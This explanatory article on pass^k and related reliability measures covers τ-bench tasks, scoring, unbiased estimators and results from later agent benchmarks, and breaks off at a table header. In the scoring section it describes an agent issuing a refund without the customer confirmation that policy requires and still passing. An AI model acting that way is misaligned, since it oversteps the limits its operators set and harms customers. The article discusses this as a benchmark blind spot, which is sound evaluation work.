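# Pass^k and the reporting of reliability for tool-using AI agents

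## How are tool-using agents tested in simulated conversations?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can use software functions, called tools, to look up and change records. Companies use such agents in customer service, where an agent might read a customer's order, work out whether the shop's rules allow a refund, and issue it. These agents are hard to test because they have to find out what the customer wants over several turns, customers with the same problem word it differently, and the right outcome depends on each business's own rules. One good conversation also proves little, because a deployed agent will handle the same kind of case thousands of times.

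The τ-bench family of tests (τ, or tau, stands for Tool-Agent-User) addresses these problems. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the original in June 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have since quoted scores from the family when launching models, according to the post that introduced Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard*. In the original paper, *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a second language model play the customer, ran whole conversations, and used software to check the results. They also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts.

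### The parts of a test

A *task* is a fixed test case with a customer's goal, a starting database and a required outcome. Tasks that share one set of tools and one rulebook form a *domain*. The original benchmark has two domains, an online shop and an airline.

Each domain has a database of invented records. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Neither the agent nor the customer can see these records directly. The agent reaches them through tools, which are Python functions that always give the same result for the same call on the same data. Seven of the retail tools change the database, and the other eight look things up, do calculations or transfer the customer to a human. Six of the airline tools change the database and seven do not.

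The agent's prompt also includes, before the conversation starts, a written *policy* explaining how the business works and what the agent may do. In retail, for instance, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID.

The *simulated user* is the language model that plays the customer, which for Yao and colleagues was a version of GPT-4. The simulated user follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. It receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Yao and colleagues deliberately left randomness in its wording, so the conversation differs each time even though the customer's goal and the starting database are the same. The simulated user ends the conversation by sending a stop marker. The agent can take at most 30 actions,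 counting both messages and tool calls.

A *trial* is one complete attempt at a task in a fresh conversation. A *trajectory* is the full record of a trial's messages and tool calls. The *harness* consists of the software, prompts, tools, simulated user and settings needed to run the test.

### Scoring the return of a water bottle

Yao and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a customer named Mei Davis. Her instructions are to return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the saving either way. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

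Mei Davis has to choose between the return and the exchange because the shop's policy lets the agent process a return or an exchange on a delivered order only once. A competent agent identifies her and looks up the order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04, the price she paid. For the exchange, the agent looks through the available versions of the bed and the chair, finds the cheapest of each, and adds up the price differences, which come to $41.64. The agent then explains that she can have only one of the two, gives her both figures, and gets her agreement to the return. Finally, it calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number, and her credit card.

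Once the conversation is over, the harness compares the result with an *answer key*, the annotated outcome for the task. One comparison concerns the database, whose final state must be identical to the state that the correct actions would have produced. Here the key contains a single change, the return of the bottle with the refund going to that credit card. Lookups leave no mark on the database, so the agent can make as many as it likes in any order. The other comparison concerns what the agent told the customer: its messages must contain the character strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each comparison yields 1 or 0, and Yao and colleagues multiply them:

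r = r_action × r_output

There is no partial credit, so an agent scores 0 if it returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64, or if it quotes both figures correctly but then exchanges the chair. The text match is literal, so "about 42 dollars" would also fail.

The method depends on every task having exactly one correct ending. If the instruction left out which card Mei Davis prefers, the simulated user might name a different one in each trial, and a valid refund would fail to match the answer key. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran a trial with gpt-4-turbo, read the trajectory and tightened the wording, repeating the process until they saw no ambiguity. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and looked closely at those with little or no success. Preparing tasks this way is slow, but it makes scoring fast and removes the need for a human judge.

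However, the score leaves out much of the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. In their example, an agent issues the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which retail policy requires before any change to the database. The final database is the same whether or not Mei Davis said yes, so the agent passes despite breaking the rule. The score also misses violations of other rules that leave no trace in the records, such as the ban on subjective recommendations. Yao and colleagues suggest that later versions could use a language model to check particular rules.

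### Rules in the tools and rules in the text

Some policy rules are also part of the tools' code. The retail exchange tool, which Yao and colleagues print in full, checks several conditions before it changes anything. The order must exist and have arrived. The items must belong to it, and each replacement must be an available version of the same product. The payment method must be on the customer's profile, and a gift card must have enough money to cover any price difference. If a check fails, the tool returns an error message and leaves the database unchanged. A tool that refuses a call the policy forbids is a *self-enforcing tool*.

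A *permissive tool* carries out any well-formed call, even a forbidden one. The airline domain uses permissive tools for actions restricted by some of its most important rules. Its policy limits which flights a customer can change or cancel, and twice includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the set of tools). Similarly, the agent has to work out the free baggage allowance from the customer's membership tier and cabin class, then enter the number of bags to charge for.

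In an airline conversation from the peer-reviewed version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which can't be changed to another flight. But the customer booked it 21 hours earlier, and the policy allows anyone to cancel within 24 hours. The agent offers to cancel and rebook, and the customer chooses only to cancel. If the booking had been three days old and uninsured, the policy would have forbidden the cancellation, but the tool would still have allowed it, so the agent would have had to apply the rule itself. The benchmark could give a wrongful cancellation a 0 because the final database would not match the answer key, but a real airline would already have lost the money.

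A single tool can enforce one rule but not another. The exchange tool blocks an order that has not arrived. It cannot detect whether the customer agreed to the exchange, though its description instructs the agent to ask.

The written policy matters more in the airline domain than in retail. When Yao and colleagues removed it from the agent's prompt, the success rate of gpt-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail and from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain. They attribute the difference to the retail rules being simpler and closer to common sense. The checks inside the retail tools may also have helped, since an agent without the policy would still see their error messages.

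### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

The dates in the table come from Sierra's own list of releases. The counts are of text tasks.

| Version | Released | Tasks by domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | June 17, 2024 | retail 115, airline 50 | 165 |
| τ²-bench | June 11, 2025 | retail 115, airline 50, telecom 114 | 279 |
| τ³-bench | March 18, 2026 | retail 114, airline 50, telecom 114, banking 97 | 375 |

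In the first version, only the agent could act on the database, and the simulated customer could only talk. This is a poor model of technical support, where customers often have to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. The agent can enable roaming in the phone company's records, but only the user can switch off airplane mode on the mock phone, which it controls through 30 tools. The agent has to talk the user through such steps. Some personas are difficult to help, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and doesn't understand terms like "APN".

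Barres and colleagues compared the normal set-up, in which the agent and customer share control, with one in which the agent held all the tools and had no customer to guide. Sharing control lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and by 25 points for its o4-mini.

Barres and colleagues used a program to generate the telecom tasks. They defined small faults, such as airplane mode being left on, and gave each one a function that creates it, the tool calls that repair it and a test that it is gone. Combining these faults produced 2,285 tasks, from which they drew a balanced sample of 114. Unlike retail, telecom is scored only on tests of the final state, such as whether the phone now has service, and has no list of figures that the agent must mention. A pass therefore means something slightly different in each domain, although both count as 1.

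Sierra reports that by 2026 the strongest models routinely completed more than 80% of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecom domains on a single try. Its *τ³-Bench* announcement introduced a harder banking domain and a voice mode, along with corrections to tasks in the three older domains. Because of those corrections, retail scores from 2024 and late 2026 do not come from exactly the same test.

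In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the banking agent is not given the bank's rules at the start and has to search for them in 698 documents during the conversation. A task needs about 19 of these documents on average. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after reading about them in the documents. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze the cards, but the rules for one card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. The score again depends on the final database. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which used version 1.0.1 of the benchmark, all but one of the 97 tasks are graded fully deterministically, without a language model as judge.

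The voice mode adds no tasks to the total. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran the existing retail, airline and telecom tasks as phone calls, with accents, background noise and interruptions. An agent can say a price in several ways, so they replaced the literal text match with a language model that checks whether the agent conveyed the information. They count 114 retail tasks, one fewer than the two earlier papers. Harbor, a framework for running the benchmark, gives a total of 375 tasks, which adds up only if there are 114 retail tasks.

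*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a newer related benchmark, tests how well a coding agent can build a customer-service agent from a company's records. The finished agent then handles conversations with simulated customers. The best system tested, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution by experts. The 23.9% figure measures skill at building agents, so it is not comparable with an ordinary τ-bench score.

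### Where the scores appear

Many readers see these benchmarks in a *model card*, a developer's published report on a model. Here the term includes system cards and launch posts with benchmark tables. A *self-reported result* is a score that a developer publishes without evidence that others can check. When Sierra launched its leaderboard, it complained that developers rarely share the prompts, settings and computing budgets behind such scores.

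A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models on one benchmark. Each entry on Sierra's leaderboard is meant to link to the experiment data, trajectories and code, and visitors can step through the recorded conversations message by message. Sierra marks a submission as verified if it includes the trajectories, and says the mark means that independent validation has confirmed the results. Outsiders can use the trajectories to check things the 0-or-1 score leaves out, such as whether the agent asked Mei Davis before it sent back her water bottle.

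## What does pass^k measure, and how is it calculated?

An agent that returns Mei Davis's water bottle correctly in one trial may get it wrong in the next, because the conversation varies between trials. The agent's success rate on a task, p, is the share of trials it would pass if the test were repeated forever. If the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of passing two trials is p × p, and the chance of passing all k trials is p^k. An agent with a 90% success rate on the Mei Davis task has a 66% chance of passing it four times out of four and a 43% chance of passing it eight times out of eight.

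Yao and colleagues defined pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", as this chance averaged over all the tasks in a test:

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass^k falls or stays the same, because every increase in k requires another success.

### Every attempt or any attempt

An older measure, pass@k ("pass at k"), has a similar name and nearly the opposite meaning. It is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. An agent fails all k trials of a task with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

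pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, which it suits because a model can write ten versions of a program, run each against unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works) and keep one that passes. According to Yao and colleagues, pass@k captures how a model discovers solutions as a developer spends more computing power on attempts. They point out that a customer-service agent, however, has only one chance to serve the customer, and it can't discard a wrong refund as it could a failed program.

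Pass@k and pass^k diverge quickly as k increases. With a success rate of 75% on a task, the chance of at least one success in three trials (pass@3) is 98%, while the chance of three successes (pass^3) is 42%. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, criticizes pass@k as "exponentially forgiving". In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) gives the example of a 20-sided die that passes when it lands on one particular face. It passes only 5% of the time, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. He would keep pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person waiting for the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes much the same distinction, recommending pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. It adds that even in coding, developers often care most about the first try.

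Both measures can be worth reporting for the same agent. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. One open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, interpret such a gap as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. The high pass@20 also means that the model can solve most of the tasks, which is useful to know for training it further.

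### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of trials

Nobody can observe p directly. A tester runs n trials of a task, counts c successes, and has to estimate p^k from those two numbers. The obvious method is to take the observed success rate and raise it to the power k, giving (c/n)^k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Yao and colleagues use a different formula:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent passes six of eight trials, and the tester wants pass^4. There are 70 ways to choose four trials from the eight, and in 15 of them all four are successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.214. The plug-in estimate is 0.75^4, or 0.316, which is about 48% higher.

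The two estimates differ because the plug-in estimate can reuse trials. The formula of Yao and colleagues gives the chance of drawing four successes from the eight trials without replacement, which is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5. The plug-in estimate draws with replacement, so the chance of success stays at 6/8 on every draw. A single successful conversation can therefore be counted up to four times, even though the repeats add no evidence that the agent can succeed more than once.

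If the agent's true success rate is 75%, the correct value of pass^4 is 0.316, and 0.214 is too low. But the tester doesn't know the true rate, and an agent with a true rate of 75% will pass exactly six of eight trials in only 31% of such experiments. In the rest, it will pass more or fewer, and a good method has to work across all of them. The table shows the estimates of pass^4 from each possible result.

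| Successes in 8 trials | Chance of this result if p = 0.75 | C(c, 4) / C(8, 4) | (c/8)^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 0.500 | 0.586 |
| 6 | 31.1% | 0.214 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 20.8% | 0.071 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| 3 or fewer | 2.7% | 0 | 0.020 or less |
| Average over many experiments | | 0.316 | 0.393 |

The plug-in estimate is right when the agent passes exactly six trials, but it is too high on average. One extra success raises it by 0.270, while one fewer lowers it by only 0.164, because the curve of p^k bends upward. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain this in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and derive the estimate's exact average, which gives the 0.393 figure.

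The other formula averages exactly 0.316. Any four different trials are independent attempts, so the chance that they all succeed is p^4. The formula takes the average over all 70 groups of four. The groups overlap, but this doesn't change the expected value of the average, which is still p^4. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). It gives 1 in the example above because only two of the eight trials failed, so any four must include a success.

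The choice of formula matters more when there are fewer trials. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, defines pass^k with the plug-in formula (c/n)^k and applies it to an agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts. This gives a pass^3 of 0.343, close to the 0.339 from the unbiased formula. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with 8 successes in 10 trials. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials consists entirely of successes. The plug-in estimate would be 16.8%.

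The unbiased formula needs at least k trials per task, so a tester who ran four trials cannot report pass^8. If the agent succeeds fewer than k times on a task, the estimate for that task is 0, even though the true chance may be above 0. If n equals k, the estimate for each task can only be 1 or 0, so pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent passed in every trial.

### Why pass^k is not pass^1 raised to the power k

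To score a whole benchmark, the tester applies the formula to each task and then averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pooling the tasks into one average success rate first, and then raising that rate to the kth power, generally gives a different quantity.

Two invented agents show how large the difference can be.

| Agent | Success rate on each task | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
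| A | 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 50% on every task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Nobody could tell agents A and B apart from a single run of the test, but they are very different products for a company that wants to use one. With agent A, the company can find out which requests always fail and send those to its staff. With agent B, any conversation might go wrong, so the staff would have to check all of them.

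Explanations of pass^k often leave out the step of averaging across tasks, because they illustrate it with a single success rate. Anthropic notes that an agent might succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, but then calculates pass^3 for an agent with one overall rate of 75%. If a test consisted of just the 90% task and the 50% task, pass^1 would be 0.7. Cubing that gives 0.343, but the actual pass^3 would be 0.427, the average of 0.9^3 and 0.5^3.

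Agents A and B are in fact the two extremes. For any agent:

(pass^1)^k ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^1

The upper bound holds because p lies between 0 and 1, so p^k is at most p on every task. The average of p^k is therefore at most the average of p. The two averages are equal only if every task has a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, as with agent A.

For the lower bound, write m for the average success rate, pass^1. The curve of p^k bends upward, so it never dips below the straight line that touches it at m:

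p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

When both sides are averaged over the tasks, the differences between p and m cancel out, because m is the average of p. This leaves pass^k ≥ m^k. For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same success rate, as with agent B. Estimating pass^k as pass^1 to the power k therefore means assuming that all tasks are equally hard for the agent.

For k = 2, the distance from the lower bound has an exact meaning. The variance of a set of numbers, a standard measure of their spread, is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The average of p² is pass^2, and the square of the average is (pass^1)², so:

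pass^2 − (pass^1)² = variance of success rates between tasks

Agent A has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, and agent B has a variance of 0. The identity also avoids the overestimate that comes from calculating the variance directly from the observed rates, c/n, which differ partly by luck. Milletarì and Kundu point out that even tasks with identical true rates can show different observed rates after a limited number of attempts.

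### GPT-4o's original retail results

The τ-bench code repository lists results for GPT-4o on the retail tasks for values of k from 1 to 4.

| k | Reported pass^k | 0.604^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.383 | 0.133 |

The reported pass^4 is almost three times what it would be if all the tasks were equally hard for GPT-4o. It is also well below the upper bound of 0.604, which GPT-4o would reach only if it passed some tasks every time and failed the rest every time, so GPT-4o falls somewhere between agents A and B.

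The variance identity gives a variance between tasks of 0.491 − 0.365 = 0.126, or a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points. The largest possible variance with an average success rate of 0.604 is 0.604 × 0.396 = 0.239. GPT-4o's variance is 53% of that, so a little over half of the variation in its results came from differences between tasks, and the rest came from chance within a task.

The chance part, pass^1 minus pass^2, is 0.113 for GPT-4o. This is the probability that it passes one trial of a task and then fails another. The reverse order is equally likely, so two trials of a randomly picked task would give different results about 23% of the time.

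The table also shows how much a success predicts further success. GPT-4o's chance of passing a randomly chosen task is 60%. If it passes once, its chance of passing the same task again is 0.491/0.604, or 81%. After two successes the chance is 88%, and after three it is 89%. The chance rises because each success is further evidence that the task is easy for GPT-4o. The agent doesn't learn between trials, since each one starts afresh.

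Yao and colleagues extend the curve to k = 8. They report that GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was about 25%, with a pass^1 of 61.2%. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%. The paper's figures may not come from the same runs as the repository's, since the paper used a version of GPT-4 as the simulated customer and the repository's default is GPT-4o. The two sets of figures still fit together well. If pass^k kept falling by the same proportion as it does between k = 3 and k = 4 in the table, pass^8 would be 24%.

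In the airline domain, the repository lists GPT-4o at 0.420, 0.273, 0.220 and 0.200 for k = 1 to 4. The ranking of models can also change with k. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an airline pass^1 of 0.360, ahead of the 0.325 for GPT-4o with ReAct prompting (a format in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action). At k = 4, Claude was behind, with 0.139 to GPT-4o's 0.160. There are only 50 airline tasks, so a gap of two percentage points equals one task, and this example illustrates the effect but doesn't settle which model is better.

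### Inability and inconsistency

An agent can have a low pass^k because it can't do many of the tasks at all, or because it can do them but not every time. Agent A's pass^8 of 0.5 is due entirely to the first cause, although people usually describe pass^k as a measure of consistency.

Pass^k should be reported alongside other figures from the same trials. Subtracting pass^2 from pass^1 removes the effect of inability, because a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to either figure. The difference is 0 for agent A and 0.25 for agent B. Another option is to sort the tasks into those that the agent always, sometimes and never solves. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate desktop software. In ten runs of each task, one agent running GPT-5 solved about 36% of tasks every time, 42% only some of the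 time, and 22% never. Making that agent more reliable on the 42% would be worth more than giving it new abilities on the 22%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues raise the related problem that an average can hide changes to individual tasks. If an update makes ten tasks reliable and ten others unreliable, pass^k may stay the same. They therefore compare the same tasks before and after a change and count how many became reliable and how many became unreliable.

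Consistency can also be measured on its own. Princeton's *Methodology*, which sets out a group of reliability measures, includes an "outcome consistency" score that is 1 if, on each task, an agent either always succeeds or always fails. An agent that never succeeds therefore gets a full score. The formula gives 0 to any task with mixed results, so nine successes in ten count the same as five in ten. A company choosing an agent needs to know both its ability and its consistency, which is a good reason to keep pass^k as the main figure and use the other measures to explain it.

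### The choice of k

A high enough k makes almost any agent look bad on pass^k, the reverse of Brooker's complaint that it makes any agent look good on pass@k. An agent with a 99% success rate on every task has a pass^8 of 92% but a pass^100 of 37%. No statistical argument favours 4 or 8, and a developer could choose whichever value suits its model.

But there is no need to choose a single k, because the same n trials yield pass^k for every k from 1 to n. The whole curve contains more information than any point on it, as the GPT-4o results show. A company can also use pass^k to work out the success rate it needs. If it wants a 90% chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right outcome, its agent must succeed on that task about 98.7% of the time. One model's pass^4 is not comparable with another's pass^8.

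### Trials that are not independent

The formula p^k is correct only for independent trials. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models the reliability of agents step by step, lists independence as an assumption behind both pass^k and pass@k. In practice, trials may not be independent, because something like a temporary fault at the model's provider can affect them all.

Suppose an agent always passes a task on good days and passes it half the time on bad days, and that good and bad days are equally common. Its overall success rate is 75%. If a tester runs eight trials on one day, the chance that they all succeed is about 50%, because they always do on a good day and almost never do on a bad one. If the tester spreads the trials over eight separate days, the chance is about 10%. The calculation is the same as for a mix of easy and hard tasks. Trials run under the same conditions tend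 to succeed or fail together, so pass^k overestimates the chance that attempts made at different times will all succeed.

Good test design removes much of the dependence between trials. Li and colleagues require that two attempts at a task share no database rows, stored tool results or side effects, and they reset everything before each trial. Testers can also spread trials over several days. Where some dependence remains, pass^k still estimates the chance that k trials under shared conditions, such as a busy afternoon, all succeed, which may be what a company wants to know.

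A cruder mistake is to count each unit test of a single program as a separate trial. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a test harness for coding agents that did this. One program passed 4 of its 10 unit tests and another passed 2 of 5. Both passed 40% of their tests, but the pass@5 formula gave them 0.976 and 1.000, a difference that came only from the number of unit tests.

### The same task or different customers

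Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Writers often explain it as the chance of serving k customers in a row. *AgentWorld* describes its 2.2% as the chance that "8 users in a row all have a good experience", and Schmid describes pass^3 as the chance of completing three consecutive rebooking requests. These descriptions are accurate only if every customer wants the same thing and the database starts in the same state each time.

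If customers instead arrive with tasks picked independently at random, the chance of serving each one correctly is pass^1, and the chance of serving all k correctly is (pass^1)^k, the lower bound given earlier. For GPT-4o in retail, the chance of serving four random customers correctly is 0.133, while the chance of succeeding at one random task in all four attempts is 0.383. Pass^k therefore overestimates the chance of serving k different customers correctly.

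Pass^k measures whether an agent treats the same case the same way each time. Yao and colleagues intended it to capture how well an agent copes with different conversations that have the same underlying meaning. In their experiments, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user. Much of the variation between trials therefore probably came from the simulated user's wording. A single run can't show how well the agent copes with such variation.

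The repeats are still more alike than real cases would be. Mei Davis has the same mood and request every time, whereas real customers with the same problem differ in mood, patience, knowledge and records. Even superficial differences can affect reliability. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

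## How far do scores fall when every repeat must succeed?

In 2024, GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell from 60% to 38% when it had to pass each task four times instead of once. Researchers have since run repeated trials with newer models and on other kinds of work, including desktop software, coding and factory statistics. Most of these models score 8 to 17 percentage points lower when a task counts as passed only if all three trials succeed.

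### Consistency of results, actions and costs

The broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), comes from Princeton University and first appeared in February 2026. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were the 165 in GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 because they contain known errors. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, and they attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the hardware and changes in server load.

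They measure consistency in three ways. One of these, *outcome consistency*, measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If p is the share of successful runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The table compares this score with the earlier all-or-nothing version and with pass^5 for a single task.

| Successes in 5 runs | Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | All-or-nothing version | pass^5 |
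|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row contains the main difference from pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure. The two measures are still closely related. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaging over tasks gives:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

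GPT-4o's retail gap of 0.113 between pass^1 and pass^2 would therefore give it an outcome consistency of about 0.55. With only five runs, the measured score tends to be slightly too high. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because its observed success rates would vary around one half by chance.

*Trajectory consistency* compares what the agent did in each run. It gives equal weight to whether two runs use each type of action in the same proportions and to how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's. An agent that looks up Mei Davis's order before the product list in one run and after it in the next gets full marks on the first measure but loses some on the second. Companies that audit their agents may care about this even when the refund is right, because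 a varying procedure is harder to check. Rabanser and colleagues concede that this consistency may matter less, or even be unwelcome, in open-ended creative work.

*Resource consistency* measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs of a task. The score is e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across these quantities. If each standard deviation were 20% of the mean, the score would be 0.82.

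*Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the Princeton study's online dashboard, gives these scores for 13 agents. The agents score between 0.82 and 0.89 on the mix of actions and between 0.70 and 0.79 on the order of actions. They thus choose much the same actions each time but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Resource consistency ranges from 0.77 to 0.85, and outcome consistency varies much more, from 0.31 to 0.77.

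These outcome scores appear to be the all-or-nothing version, the share of the 26 tasks on which all five runs agreed, because every score is a multiple of 1/26. One agent with an accuracy of only 32.1% scores 0.69, while another with an accuracy of 80.8% scores 0.65. The weaker agent gets most of its consistency from failing, since it must have failed at least 40% of the tasks in all five runs.

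On the same reading, the results also set limits on pass^5. The most accurate agent succeeded in 83.1% of its runs and had mixed results on six tasks. It must have solved between 17 and 20 of the 26 tasks in every run, which gives a pass^5 of between 65% and 77%. Another agent was nearly as accurate, at 78.5%, but had mixed results on 13 tasks, so its pass^5 must be between 38% and 50%. A company that saw only the two accuracy figures would think the agents were close substitutes.

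### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues find large gains in accuracy over 24 months of model releases, but only small gains in an overall reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other explanations, such as differences in difficulty.

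The overall score needs careful interpretation because it is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness measures how well an agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. All 13 agents on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* dashboard score between 0.85 and 0.99 on robustness, so this part has little room to rise, which makes reliability look slower to improve. Predictability is based on the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the actual result. An agent that always claimed to be 100% sure would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. This part will therefore tend to rise with accuracy, which makes reliability look less separate from accuracy than the name suggests.

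Outcome consistency alone is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues found that it remained low across all the models, and that even current frontier models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Consistency can't lag behind accuracy forever, since an agent that succeeded every time would also be perfectly consistent. But an agent that sometimes fails can still be very inconsistent, as the one with 78.5% accuracy shows.

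Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Some of the difference is probably because a small model that can't do a task fails it every time, which the measure counts as consistent.

### From one success to three

Pass^3 does not reward an agent for failing consistently. Several benchmarks now report it alongside the ordinary success rate, usually from three trials per task.

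*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the user. The 240 tasks are of three types. In 100 base tasks, the driver makes a request that the agent can carry out. In 90 "hallucination" tasks, a tool or piece of information is missing, and the agent has to admit that it can't help. In 50 "disambiguation" tasks, the driver leaves out a detail, such as which route to take to Paris. The agent should check for a stored preference and ask only if there isn't one.

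The CAR-bench leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a success rate of 67% and a pass^3 of 58%. GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher success rate, 68%, but a lower pass^3, 53%. The leaderboard's note describes the success rate as success in at least one trial, which would be pass@3, but this is probably a mistake. If it were right, GPT-5 would have almost no gap between pass@3 and pass^3 on base and hallucination tasks, whereas Kirmayr and colleagues report large gaps on all three types of task. According to the formula in *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to improve agents on the benchmark, each type counts for a third of the leaderboard's averages, so a disambiguation task has twice the weight of a base task.

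Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran computer-use agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks. When all three runs had to succeed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 70.2% to 61.2%, GPT-5's from 57.6% to 45.4%, and Kimi 2.5's from 50.8% to 35.7%.

Coding agents lose a larger share of their successes. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 284 tasks: 124 questions about a codebase, 90 assignments to write tests and 70 to reorganise existing code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had a single-trial success rate of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. In a minimal harness, the same model scored 38.0% and 28.9%. Codex's advantage therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points on a single trial to 0.3 points, or about one task, when all three trials had to succeed.

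One model's lead over another can also grow when every trial must succeed. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 4.6 was only 3.3 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on a single trial but 8.5 points ahead on pass^3. Some of the inconsistency between trials may come from the scoring. A language model judges each solution against a checklist, which averages 10 to 17 items depending on the type of task, and one failed mandatory item fails the whole trial. An agent could therefore appear inconsistent because the judge scored a single mandatory item differently from one trial to the next.

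*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models and has no simulated customer. It gave 13 models 97 tasks based on industrial quality projects, with three attempts at each. The agent receives data in stages, runs statistical checks and, depending on the results, should continue with the next analysis, switch to a different one or stop. An attempt passes only if every such decision is correct. Across the 13 models, pass@3 ranges from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. GPT-6 Astra's results, summed across task types, show that it succeeded in about 31% of attempts and passed 28.9% of tasks all three times.

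| Source | Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass^1 |
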